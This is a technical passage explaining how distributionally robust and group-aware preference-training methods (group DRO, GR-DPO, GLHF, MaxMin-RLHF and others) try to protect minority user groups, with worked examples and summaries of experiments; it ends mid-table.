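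This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because nobody left a service and the researchers assigned workers to a dialect whether or not they spoke it. The minority was also more satisfied than the majority, which the loss hadn't predicted. The workers' comments suggest that they valued a completed slang word more than a completed common one. Even when DRO lowers a group's loss, the effect on satisfaction can differ.

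### Mistakes that look like neglected users

DRO gives more weight to examples with high losses, and mislabeled examples usually have high losses. Hashimoto and colleagues warned that corrupted data can easily resemble a minority. Suppose 5% of examples are mislabeled and have a loss of 2, a neglected group making up 20% has a loss of 1, and the rest have a loss of 0.2. The mislabeled examples get a quarter of the adversary's weight at α = 0.2 and all of it at α = 0.05.

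Inconsistent choices cause a similar problem even when every label is genuine. If a group's members pick between two responses at random, no model can bring their average preference loss below 0.69. For a group that agrees 98% of the time, the minimum is 0.10. An adversary that weights groups only by their losses will give more weight to the first group, though further training can't help that group.

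Zhai and colleagues tested CVaR and chi-squared DRO on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. With 5,049 training cases, both methods did worse than ordinary training, even for the worst-off demographic group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The researchers then repeatedly removed the cases with the highest losses, 1,000 in total, and DRO became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, DRO got much worse, while ordinary training was barely affected.

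The proposed remedy, DORO, discards a fraction ε of the examples with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. In the example with 5% mistakes, ε = 0.05 removes exactly the mistakes, but ε = 0.25 also removes the neglected group, leaving only people with a loss of 0.2. The developer has to guess the true error rate, because ε must be at least that high. Guessing is harder for preferences than for reoffending, because annotators can disagree about a response through differences in taste as well as carelessness, and a low rate of agreement alone doesn't show which is the cause.

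Another approach restricts which examples the adversary can group. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) allows only groups that a simple rule can pick out. Random label errors don't follow a simple rule, so the adversary can't isolate them, but it can still isolate a minority with a recognizable feature. On two image datasets with added label noise, this worked much better than methods that upweight every error. It offers little to users whose unusual tastes have no simple relation to anything in the data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) notes that many attempts to combine distributional robustness with robustness to corrupted data still lack efficient algorithms with guarantees.

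In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use a simpler method. They train a model briefly in the ordinary way, record which examples it gets wrong, and train a second model with those examples repeated. CVaR training instead selects the high-loss examples again at every step. Across two image and two text tasks, the simpler method raised accuracy for the worst group by an average of 16.2 percentage points over ordinary training and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It clearly beat CVaR training and closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, which had full group labels. However, it needed a small validation set with group labels to choose its settings, so a developer can't use it for groups that nobody has identified.

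### Group DRO

With named groups, the adversary chooses a weight q_g for each group, and the weights add up to 1. The weighted average of the groups' losses is highest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. Group DRO therefore minimizes the highest group loss, whatever the groups' sizes.

Moving all the weight to the worst group at every step makes training unstable, because the worst group keeps changing. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, shift the weights gradually instead:

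new q_g = q_g · exp(step size × loss of g) / (sum of the same product over all groups).

The learner then takes a training step in which each group's examples count in proportion to its weight. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5, their losses are 0.4 and 0.9, and the step size is 1. The products are 0.5 × e^0.4 = 0.746 and 0.5 × e^0.9 = 1.230, and dividing each by their sum gives new weights of 0.38 and 0.62. If the losses stay the same, another step gives 0.27 and 0.73. The second group's weight stops rising once its loss falls to the first group's level. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the gap between the average of the learner's models and the best possible model shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. The method took less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

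Training with fixed weights can fail to protect the worst-off group, even when the weights are the adversary's best ones. In the running example, those weights are 4/11 for A and 7/11 for B, which make y and z equally good on average, so a learner trained with them could answer y every time and give A nothing. Changing weights prevent this because A's weight would rise as soon as the learner moved toward y. With neural networks, suitable fixed weights may not exist at all. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which the group DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a worst loss of 1.0.

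### Why large models needed regularization

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer:

- Waterbirds asks whether a photograph shows a waterbird or a landbird. Waterbirds usually appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land.
- CelebA asks whether a celebrity's hair is blond. Only 1,387 of 162,770 images show blond men.
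- MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, but not always.

At first, group DRO did little better than ordinary training on two of the three tasks. The networks were large enough to fit almost every training example, so the losses of all groups fell almost to zero and the adversary had little effect. The rare groups did badly only on new examples. The researchers therefore limited how closely the networks could fit the data, by penalizing large parameters 1,000 to 10,000 times as strongly as usual on the image tasks and by stopping training early on the text task.

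| Task and training | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
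| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Regularization made ordinary training worse for the rarest images. When a network can't fit every example, minimizing the average loss leaves the errors on rare images, because they affect the average least. On Waterbirds with the strong regularization penalty, ordinary training got 36% of the worst group's training images right, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

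The model was still less accurate on new images from small groups than on their training images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples from the group and C is a constant, so a group with a hundredth as many examples as another gets ten times the addition. This raised the worst group's accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Sampling every group with equal frequency worked nearly as well on the image tasks. On MultiNLI, it reached 64.8% for the worst group, less than ordinary training did, because the network fit the rarest group at the expense of others.

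The loss in average accuracy may not stay modest when group DRO is applied to preferences. A waterbird on land is still a waterbird, so a network that learns to classify by the bird itself can be accurate for every group. But groups A and B want different answers to the same prompt, and learning better features doesn't remove that conflict. GR-DPO, the version of group DRO that Ramesh and colleagues built for preference training, avoids the conflict by giving the model the user's group as an input. If each prompt appears in only one comparison, though, a large model can still memorize both groups' training choices without learning how to answer either group on a new prompt.

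### Robustness to noise is a different goal

Several preference-training methods use DRO to deal with unreliable labels, and some do the opposite of protecting a minority. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced Dr. DPO, which reweights comparisons in the DPO loss. If h is the log of the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, the loss is

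−β′ · log E[exp(h/β′)], which gives each comparison a weight proportional to exp(h/β′).

The weight is highest for comparisons the model already predicts well, although Wu and colleagues describe this as optimizing against the worst case. In their example, with β′ = 0.1, a comparison with h = −0.1 gets a weight of 2.0 and one with h = −1.0 gets a weight of 0.0. An adversary trying to raise the loss would swap these weights.

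Suppose that, given a pair of responses, 80% of people choose x and 20% choose y. Let p be the model's probability for x. Ordinary DPO has its lowest loss at p = 0.8. At the default setting of β′ = 1, the Dr. DPO loss is −log(0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)), which is lowest at p = 1, so training treats the 20% who chose y as errors.

That is useful when the minority labels are errors. When Wu and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, Dr. DPO predicted 58.8% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 55.2% for DPO. GPT-4 picked Dr. DPO's responses over the dataset's chosen ones 61.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for DPO's. But *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels according to length, so that shorter responses tended to win, and Dr. DPO did worse than DPO once the flips reached 20%. A real group that likes short answers could produce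 the same pattern, and the comparisons alone would not distinguish it from noise.

Other methods build this treatment of disagreement into their assumptions. *RE-PO* (2025) assumes that every pair has one correct preference and estimates whether each recorded label matches it. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), which concerns image generators, acknowledges that minority labels mix mistakes with genuine differences of taste, but its method favours the labels that agree with the general public.

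DPO-PRO, which Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, trains against an adversary but does not divide people into groups. For each pair of responses, the adversary can move the probability q that people prefer the first one by up to √(ρq(1 − q)), where ρ sets the size of the uncertainty set. It moves q away from the response the model currently favours. If q = 0.8 and ρ = 0.25, the adversary lowers q to 0.6, and training settles on 0.6 instead of 0.8. The method discourages confidence where people disagree. This may incidentally help a minority, but the correction is the same whether the disagreement comes from a consistent group or from random errors. When each pair has only one yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1 and the method reduces to ordinary DPO unless the developer softens the labels.

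Robustness to a changing population comes closer to guaranteeing users a minimum. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) starts from a training population in which one kind of preference dominates and trains for the worst case within a ball of distributions around the whole preference distribution. The ball protects a minority only if it is large enough to include that minority's own distribution. Kim and colleagues object that the worst case in such a ball can also put weight on very unlikely prompts and responses, which makes training too cautious.

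*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) lets the adversary change the groups' shares, the prompts each group asks, and the preferences within each group, each within its own radius. Guarding against the last two makes the model more robust to changes within a group but doesn't give any group priority. Guarding against the first is a limited version of group DRO. If the radius for shares is ρ, the adversary can raise a group's weight by at most ρ above its share of the training data. In the running example, with utilities in place of DPO losses, a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary raise B's weight to 0.3. By the first table, the learner still answers x and B still gets 0. The learner switches to z when the radius exceeds 0.13 and to the max-min lottery when it exceeds 0.44. The adversary can put all the weight on B, as in group DRO, only when the radius reaches 0.8.

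The smallest group also determines how much data the method needs. Under assumptions that include a simplified, log-linear policy, Jian and Yang prove that the error in the fitted parameters shrinks roughly as the fourth root of the number of comparisons from that group. By that bound, halving the error takes about sixteen times as many comparisons from the group, and extra data from other groups doesn't help.

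## Preference training when the model is told the user's group

Many services hold information about the user, such as saved instructions, account settings or a memory of past conversations. If this information shows which group the user belongs to, the developer can pass it to the model and train a group-conditioned policy, which can answer each group differently. This removes most of the conflict between groups, but a group can still do badly if the model learns that group's preferences poorly. GR-DPO, the method of Ramesh and colleagues, addresses this by giving the most weight in training to the group whose choices the model fits worst. Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), which Brodkey and colleagues published in October 2026, is instead designed to serve each group about as well as the best single lottery for that group would.

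### How much a group label changes

In the running example, group A (80% of users) wants the short answer x, group B wants the full derivation y, and both tolerate the intermediate answer z. With a reference model that gives each response a probability of one third and a KL penalty of β = 0.1, ordinary training on average utilities gave B an expected utility of 0.14. If every prompt includes the user's group, the same formula puts 95% on x when A asks and 98% on y when B asks, and both groups get an expected utility of 0.99. When the model has to use the same response probabilities for both groups, it can't give both more than 0.636.

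Ramesh and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the reward for each group is known and the policy can be any function of the prompt and the group label, the policy that standard KL-penalized training produces also maximizes the lowest penalized reward of any group. This is because each group's prompts carry its own label, so improving the answers for B does not worsen those for A, and a single policy can give every group its best answers. Adding a max-min objective at this stage therefore cannot raise that minimum any further.

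A max-min objective can still matter while the model is learning what each group wants, because one set of parameters must fit every group from a limited number of comparisons and may fit some much better than others. GR-DPO applies the max-min objective to this problem.

The benefit also depends on the label being correct. If the model mistakes a member of B for a member of A, that user gets A's lottery, which is worth only 0.03 to them. In this example, the shared max-min lottery is better for a group once the model mislabels more than about 37% of its members.

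### The GR-DPO objective and its updates

Let D_g be the comparisons from group g. For a prompt s from that group, let t⁺ be the chosen response and t⁻ the rejected one, and define

h = log[π(t⁺ | s, g)/π₀(t⁺ | s, g)] − log[π(t⁻ | s, g)/π₀(t⁻ | s, g)].

This is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. The group's loss L_g is the average of −log σ(βh) over D_g, which is the ordinary DPO loss with the label added to the prompt. GR-DPO then solves

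minimize over π the highest L_g = minimize over π the maximum over q of Σ q_g L_g,

where the weights q_g are non-negative and add up to 1. The label can be a number or a description in words.

Training alternates between the weights and the model:

1. Draw one comparison at random from the whole dataset. If group g supplied N_g of the N comparisons, it comes up with probability N_g/N.
2. Compute the loss ℓ on that comparison and multiply q_g by exp(η · (N/N_g) · ℓ), where η is a step size.
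3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Change the model's parameters in the direction that lowers ℓ, by an amount proportional to q_g · N/N_g.

This is the weight update from group DRO, applied to one comparison at a time. The factor N/N_g corrects for group size. Suppose A supplies 80% of the comparisons, B supplies 20%, every comparison has a loss of 0.69, and η is 0.1. Each draw from A adds 0.1 × 1.25 × 0.69 = 0.086 to the logarithm of A's weight, and each draw from B adds 0.1 × 5 × 0.69 = 0.345 to the logarithm of B's. Ten typical draws include eight from A and two from B, so each logarithm grows by 0.69 and the weights end up equal. Without the correction, the logarithm of A's weight would grow four times as fast as B's only because A has more data.

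Within a group, the step is larger for comparisons that the model ranks wrongly. The DPO gradient contains the factor σ(score of t⁻ − score of t⁺), which is close to 1 when the model strongly favours the rejected response, t⁻, and close to 0 when it strongly favours the chosen response, t⁺. A comparison therefore has the most influence when its group has accumulated high losses and the model ranks the pair wrongly.

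### What the convergence result covers

Ramesh and colleagues prove that after T steps the expected worst-group loss exceeds the lowest possible worst-group loss by at most an amount proportional to 1/√T. This bound also grows in proportion to √(N/N_min), where N is the total number of comparisons and N_min is the number from the smallest group. If the smallest group falls from 20% of the data to 1%, reaching the same bound takes 20 times as many steps. Drawing every group equally often would replace N/N_min with the number of groups, which is much smaller when one group is rare. The researchers nevertheless drew groups in proportion to their size because they found that version the most numerically stable.

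The proof needs a loss that is convex in the model's parameters. Log-linear policies with a uniform reference model satisfy this. In a log-linear policy,

π(t | s, g) is proportional to exp(θ · φ(s, g, t)),

where the features φ are fixed and training changes only θ. This corresponds to training the last layer of a language model and leaving the rest alone. The main language-model experiment instead adjusted all the layers, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also concerns the average of the parameters over all T steps, whereas the algorithm returns the final ones.

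Even where the theorem applies, it bounds the loss only on the comparisons in the dataset. A developer who wants to guarantee a minimum for future users also needs an argument about how well the model predicts choices outside the dataset.

### Trading the worst group against the average

Concentrating on the worst group can lower performance for everyone else, so Ramesh and colleagues also offer a compromise:

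(1 − χ) · Σ μ_g L_g + χ · (highest L_g).

The developer chooses the fixed weights μ_g and a number χ between 0 and 1. At χ = 1 the formula is GR-DPO, and at χ = 0 it is an ordinary weighted average. Equivalently, an adversary controls only a fraction χ of the total weight, so group g's weight stays between (1 − χ)μ_g and (1 − χ)μ_g + χ.

The choice of μ_g can matter as much as χ. Suppose groups A and B must share one lottery, and each group's loss is 1 minus its utility. With equal weights, χ = 0 selects the compromise z, which has an average utility of 0.65 across the two groups, compared with 0.5 for x or y. The adversary can raise B's weight to 0.5 + 0.5χ. Once χ exceeds about 0.27, that weight passes 7/11, the threshold for the max-min lottery, and any higher χ gives the same result as χ = 1.

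In simulations, the researchers raised χ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The worst group's loss fell and the average loss rose, consistent with the formula. They leave for future work how to set χ in a real application.

### Tests on simulated groups

The simulations used two groups, eight possible responses and 300 comparisons. Ramesh and colleagues varied the groups' sizes, using a ratio of 80 to 20, and how hard the groups' preferences were to learn. One group compared each response with the one most different from it, which gives clear choices, while the other compared each response with the one most similar to it.

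They tested GR-DPO alongside GR-IPO, which uses the loss from Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). When each pair of responses has only one recorded choice, the DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, so training can push the rejected response's probability toward zero despite the KL penalty. IPO replaces the logarithm with

(h − 1/(2β))²,

which gives h a finite target. For log-linear policies, the best parameters at given group weights then come from a weighted regression with an exact formula.

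When the groups differed only in size, giving them equal total weight did almost as well as the robust methods. In one version of the simulation, equal weighting exactly matched GR-IPO. The robust methods did clearly better when one group was also harder to learn, because equal weighting corrects for the amount of data but not for its difficulty. Ramesh and colleagues say that when groups have similar amounts of data and similar difficulty, their approach is not significantly better than standard training.

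The simulations also give a reason not to treat loss as a measure of satisfaction, since a lower worst-group loss didn't always mean a better outcome for the worst-off group. Because the true rewards were known, the researchers could calculate how much reward each group lost when it received the response that the trained model ranked highest. When both groups had the same features but different reward parameters, and one group was harder to learn, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO on held-out comparisons, yet the worst-off group lost more reward under GR-IPO. That group lost the least reward under GR-DPO, so the problem doesn't affect every robust method.

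### Five countries and a small language model

For a test on real survey data, Ramesh and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, which contains 2,554 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as politics, religion and technology. For each question it records what percentage of people in a country chose each option. The researchers took five countries as their groups:

| Country | Questions |
|---|---|
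| Japan | 712 |
| Nigeria | 572 |
| Egypt | 570 |
| India | 376 |
| China | 309 |

The experiment used Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. Each prompt asked for the "opinion of people in" a named country, listed the options, and requested a single-letter answer. The model first learned to produce the most popular option in each country. Preference training then used that option as the chosen response and a random other option as the rejected one. This test compared GR-IPO with IPO and did not include GR-DPO.

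Averaged over five training runs, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss than IPO and a smaller gap between countries. It also ranked the popular option above the other one more often for the worst-off country. Ramesh and colleagues plot these results without stating the values. The two countries with the highest losses were already the worst predicted before preference training, and GR-IPO raised their weights during training. If the charts number the countries in the order the paper lists them, these are Egypt and Japan. Neither is short of data, which would fit the simulation finding that robust training helps most when groups differ in difficulty.

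The evidence is thin for a claim about a minimum. The test set is 10% of the data, with about 31 questions for China, so one more correct answer raises China's accuracy by about three percentage points. The loss is also hard to relate to anything a user would notice. With β = 0.01, the target for h is 50. If the reference model gives two options equal probability, h = 10 makes the popular one 22,000 times as likely as the other, while h = 20 makes it nearly 500 million times as likely. The loss drops from 1,600 to 900, but users will almost always get the popular option in both cases.

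Including the country in the prompt also removes the conflict that a shared policy would face, because the model can give one answer about Nigeria and another about Japan. The test therefore shows that weighting can make learning more even across countries, but not how GR-IPO would divide satisfaction among groups that must receive the same response.

### The dissenters inside a group

Suppose 40% of a country chooses option 1, 35% chooses option 2 and 25% chooses option 3. The training data contain only pairs in which option 1 wins, so option 2 loses as often as option 3 despite being nearly as popular as option 1. The data would look the same if everyone had chosen option 1. A policy that always answers with option 1 fits these comparisons perfectly but gives 60% of people an answer they didn't choose.

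The accuracy figures don't measure disagreement within a country, because the test comparisons, like the training data, record only each country's most popular view. High worst-group accuracy shows that the model can identify that view in every country, but not that it matches the spread of views within each country or guarantees any minimum to people with minority views. Using individual answers or the full percentages would at least let the training data represent the disagreement.

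The task also differs from serving users in these countries. A model can correctly predict what most Egyptians think about a political question and still not give a useful answer to an Egyptian user who asks about it.

### A low loss can leave a group badly served

The DPO loss depends only on how much the probability of the chosen response has changed relative to that of the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of 10%, and training changes these to 5% for the chosen response and 0.1% for the rejected one. Then h = log 0.5 − log 0.01 = 3.9. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52. But the group now receives its chosen response half as often as before, and almost 95% of the time it receives a response that wasn't in the comparison.

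Comparing groups by their losses is also difficult, because the lowest possible loss is higher for a divided group than for a united one. In the table, members of the united group agree 98% of the time, while the divided group splits evenly. The two policies differ only in how confidently they predict the united group's choices.

| Prediction for the united group's favourite | Loss, united group | Loss, divided group | Highest loss |
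|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 55% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The two policies are equally good when judged by their highest group loss, even though the second has barely learned what the united group wants. Under GR-DPO, both groups start with the same loss, and the policy may learn a good deal about the united group before the weights shift. But as the divided group's weight grows, training on the united group slows, while further training on the divided group achieves nothing.

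Brodkey and colleagues object that minimizing the highest loss doesn't reward improvements for the other groups, even if the model could fit their choices much better. They propose measuring the difference between the utility each group gets and the utility it could have had.

### Competing with each group's own best lottery

GLHF works with a single prompt and a fixed list of m possible responses. The developer names K groups in advance, and a user may belong to several of them. For each group, the standard of comparison is the best fixed lottery, meaning the one lottery that would give the group's members the highest average utility if they all received it. Both this lottery and every lottery that the policy serves must stay within a set KL divergence τ of the reference model. Group distortion is then

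average utility from the group's best fixed lottery / average utility from the policy.

A distortion of 1.25 means that the group gets 80% of what its best fixed lottery would give it. Distortion can be below 1 because the policy may give different lotteries to different members of a group. In the running example, the best fixed lottery for all users together always gives x and averages 0.8. A policy that gives x to A and y to B averages 1, so its distortion for the group of all users is 0.8.

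Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a lottery that no other lottery beats on average. If no user belonged to more than one group, the developer could use NLHF to find a lottery for each group. This doesn't work when groups overlap, because a woman over 45 who works from home belongs to three groups but can receive only one lottery. The developer could treat every combination of memberships as its own group, but five overlapping groups can produce 32 combinations and twenty can produce over a million. Most combinations would have too few users to learn from.

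### Specialists and the mixture a user receives

GLHF keeps a "specialist" for each group, consisting of a lottery and a weight. Every specialist starts with the reference lottery and a weight of 1/K. When a user arrives, GLHF mixes the lotteries of the specialists for all of that user's groups. Each lottery's share is proportional to its specialist's weight times the group's learning rate, which falls as the group accumulates data. The mixture stays within the KL limit because each lottery in it does.

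The user then compares two responses. In the version that performed best, GLHF draws one response from the current mixture and the other at random from the rest of the list. If the mixture gives the winner probability p and the loser probability p′, the scores are

winner: p′/(p + p′), loser: −p/(p + p′), all other responses: 0.

A comparison gets a high score when a rare response beats a common one and a low score when a common response beats a rare one. The mixture's average score is always zero, since p · p′ − p′ · p = 0. A specialist with a positive average score would therefore have done better than the mixture on this comparison.

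Suppose a user belongs to two groups whose specialists have equal weights and learning rates of 0.5. The first specialist gives responses a, b and c probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the second gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the mixture gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the user prefers a to b, a scores 0.5 and b scores −0.5. The first specialist's average score is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the second's is −0.2. GLHF multiplies their weights by 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1 and 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, so the next user in both groups gets a mixture that is 55% the first specialist. GLHF also moves some of each specialist's probability from b to a, and leaves other groups' specialists unchanged.

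These two kinds of update explain why the method works. In the example, the total weight is unchanged because one specialist gains what the other loses. In general the total stays small, even after adjustments for changing learning rates. If a specialist kept outperforming the mixture among its own group's members, its weight would keep multiplying and eventually exceed the limit on the total, so no specialist can beat the mixture by much on average. The shifts in probability within each specialist ensure that no fixed lottery beats that specialist by much either. Therefore, no fixed lottery can beat the mixture by much in any group.

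After training, GLHF averages the policies from all rounds. To answer a new user, the system can pick a round at random and use that round's mixture for the user's groups.

### The guarantee and group size

Brodkey and colleagues measure how far a policy is from this ideal by its exploitability in each group. This is the largest margin, meaning the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, by which any permitted fixed lottery beats the policy among the group's members. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the following bound holds for every group at once:

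exploitability in group k ≤ 8√(RH/(T p_k)) + 8RH/(T p_k).

T is the number of users who each supply one comparison, and p_k is group k's share of users, so T p_k is the expected number of comparisons from that group. R is m − 1 when GLHF draws one response from the current mixture, and m(m − 1)/2 when it picks pairs uniformly at random. H is τ plus terms that grow logarithmically with the number of groups and 1/δ, and even more slowly with T.

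Adding groups therefore requires little extra data, but protecting small groups requires much more. For the same margin, a group with 5% of users needs four times as many users in total as a group with 20%, and halving the margin takes about four times as much data. The constants are also large. With four responses, six groups, τ = 0.5 and about 3,000 users, roughly the situation in the coffee study described below, the formula at 95% confidence gives a margin of 0.85 for all users and 2.6 for a group of 14%. A margin above 1 guarantees nothing, so the bound does not protect the smaller group. Reducing its margin to 0.1 would take nearly 200,000 comparisons from its members.

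A small margin turns into a guarantee of utility if each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. With utilities from 0 to 1, and β now measuring how reliably choices follow utility,

group's average utility ≥ (best fixed lottery's average)/F − 2 · (exploitability bound)/β,

where F is the same factor that limits NLHF's distortion across the whole population. At β = 4, F is 2.07, so with unlimited data each group gets at least 48% of what its best fixed lottery would provide. No method can guarantee every group a better fraction in the worst case, because group membership might reveal nothing about what people want.

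### Why groups that agree do better

The 48% guarantee allows for groups whose members disagree completely. A method can choose the wrong response for such a group because comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. This problem disappears if all members have the same favourite, because every member then prefers that favourite to what they would get from a policy that never offers it.

Brodkey and colleagues turn this into a second bound. Let the residual be the average of the utilities that members would get from their own favourites, minus the average from the group's best fixed lottery. With unlimited data,

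group's average utility ≥ best fixed lottery's average − (F − 1) · residual.

If members share a favourite and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, the residual is zero and the distortion approaches 1. In the running example, this applies to A and B separately. For all users together, favourites average 1 and the best fixed lottery averages 0.8, so the residual is 0.2. At β = 4, the second bound guarantees an average of 0.585, while the general bound guarantees 0.386. A tight KL limit can also produce a residual, even when members agree completely, by preventing the policy from always giving their shared favourite.

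The result therefore depends heavily on how the developer defines the groups. If the developer names only one group containing all users, the model could always answer x and achieve a distortion of 1 while B gets nothing. Naming B as a group fixes this, but a group such as "people over 45" may itself contain subgroups like A and B.

Overlap between groups can also hide badly served users. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user who all want the same response, worth 1, and value the alternative at 0. One group contains types 1 and 2, and another contains types 2 and 3. A policy that gives the good response only to type 2 gives both groups an average of 0.5, half the best possible, because type 2 counts toward both averages. But types 1 and 3, two thirds of all users, get nothing. Adding a third group that contains all users would reveal the problem, since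 its average is only a third of the best possible.

GLHF's guarantee is also relative to each group's best fixed lottery, so if that lottery averages only 0.3, matching it gives the group 0.3. Brodkey and colleagues contrast this with a method by Brenden Latham and Mehrdad Moharrami, in which the developer sets minimum utility levels for protected groups and maximizes average utility subject to them. Those absolute minimums may be unattainable, whereas each group's best fixed lottery exists by definition.

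### Four coffees

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF against known utilities using ratings from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people scored four coffees from 1 to 5. They rescaled these ratings to utilities from 0 to 1. They set aside 375 respondents to help choose the groups and analysed the other 3,369. The groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people who rated their coffee expertise at 4 or less, parents, and people who work mainly from home. The smallest group, those aged 45 or over, had 483 members.

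Each training respondent supplied one simulated comparison, in which the higher-rated coffee won and a coin toss settled ties. The reference lottery gave all four coffees equal probability, and the KL limit of 0.5 capped any one coffee's probability at about 73%. The researchers trained on 90% of respondents, measured distortion on the rest, and repeated this over 100 splits of the data.

| Policy | Uses group membership | Worst-group distortion, coffee | Worst-group distortion, written answers |
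|---|---|---|---|
| GLHF | Yes | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone as the only group | No | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | No | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained, equal probabilities | No | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For the coffees, training a single lottery for the whole population (NLHF) left the worst-off group worse off than no training. That group got roughly 78% of its best fixed lottery's utility under NLHF, 89% with no training, when every coffee was equally likely, and 93% under GLHF. NLHF worked as intended for the population as a whole, with a distortion of 1.005. But in the sample set aside earlier, the preferences of older people, women and people with less expertise tended to run opposite to the population's, so giving the population's favourites more probability left less for theirs.

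This became clearer as the researchers loosened the KL limit from 0.05 to 1. NLHF served the population better but those three groups worse. GLHF's worst-group distortion fell from 1.11 to 1.07, because it could use the extra freedom differently for different people. GLHF also did slightly better than NLHF for the whole population, with a distortion of 0.992, so in this study the worst-off group's gain didn't make the average result worse.

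GLHF's advantage over the untrained lottery is much smaller than its advantage over NLHF, and it depends on reliable choices. With very noisy simulated choices (β at 1 or below) and pairs picked uniformly at random, GLHF had slightly higher worst-group distortion than the lottery. At β = 4, GLHF scored 1.09 when it drew one response from the current mixture, and NLHF scored 1.27.

### Six explanations of a blue sky

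In the other study, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six written answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. Four answers were correct and varied in technical detail and style. Two were wrong, including one that attributed the colour to light reflected from the oceans.

The model rated each answer separately, and Brodkey and colleagues randomly combined ratings from the same persona to create 1,497 simulated respondents. Reshuffling the ratings barely changed the results. GLHF's worst-group distortion was 1.07, compared with 1.36 for NLHF. Unlike in the coffee study, NLHF did much better than the untrained lottery, partly because the lottery gave a wrong answer a third of the time. Training for the population helps even the worst-off group when the main task is to avoid responses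 that nearly everyone dislikes. It did harm in the coffee study because the groups disagreed about which coffees were good.

Both studies assume that one step on the rating scale is worth the same to everyone and that the lowest rating has zero utility. The zero point matters because distortion is a ratio. If a group could have had a utility of 0.6 and gets 0.5, its distortion is 1.2, but adding 1 to every utility reduces it to 1.07 without changing anyone's preferences. The researchers also chose some groups because those groups disagreed with the population, and they explored the coffee data before choosing the groups. Both choices make a group-conditioned method look more useful than it might be for groups that a developer picked for other reasons.

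The main results come from the setting in which choices always follow the ratings. In that setting β and F are both infinite, so the theory guarantees nothing, and GLHF's good performance is an empirical finding. GLHF also stored a separate probability for each of four or six responses, while a language model would have to learn what every group wants across millions of prompts. None of the competing methods was given the respondents' groups, so the studies measure how much that information helps, but not whether GLHF uses it better than GR-DPO would.

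## Max-min training with a separate reward model for each group

A group-conditioned policy needs to be told which group the user belongs to. If the developer can't or won't provide that information, everyone who sends the same prompt gets a response drawn from the same distribution, so responses that suit one group better may suit another worse. Chakraborty and colleagues' method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a shared policy to raise the expected reward of whichever group is currently worst-off. It uses group membership only during training, and can infer it from people's choices if nobody has recorded it.

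### The algorithm

Let r_g be the reward model for group g. The objective is to choose the policy π that maximizes

lowest expected r_g of any group − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL penalty is the same for every group, so it doesn't affect which group is lowest.

To find unlabelled groups, Chakraborty and colleagues use expectation-maximization (EM), a standard technique for data that come from several hidden sources. The dataset must show which comparisons came from the same person. The developer picks the number of groups, starts with one reward model for each, and repeats two steps until the groups settle:

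1. For each user, multiply together the probabilities that a reward model gives to all of that user's choices. Assign the user to the group whose model gives the highest product.
2. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of its assigned users.

The developer then trains the language model:

1. Estimate each group's expected reward under the current policy.
2. Find the group with the lowest.
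3. Take a training step that raises that group's reward, less the KL penalty, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.
4. Return to the first step.

### Why the target flips between groups

A training step for one group can overshoot and leave another group much worse off. In the running example, group A gets a utility of 1 from the short answer x, 0 from the derivation y and 0.7 from the compromise z, while group B gets 0, 1 and 0.6. Suppose each step multiplies a response's probability by exp(5 × its utility for the chosen group) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

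| Step | Trained for | Probabilities of x, y, z | Utility for A | Utility for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
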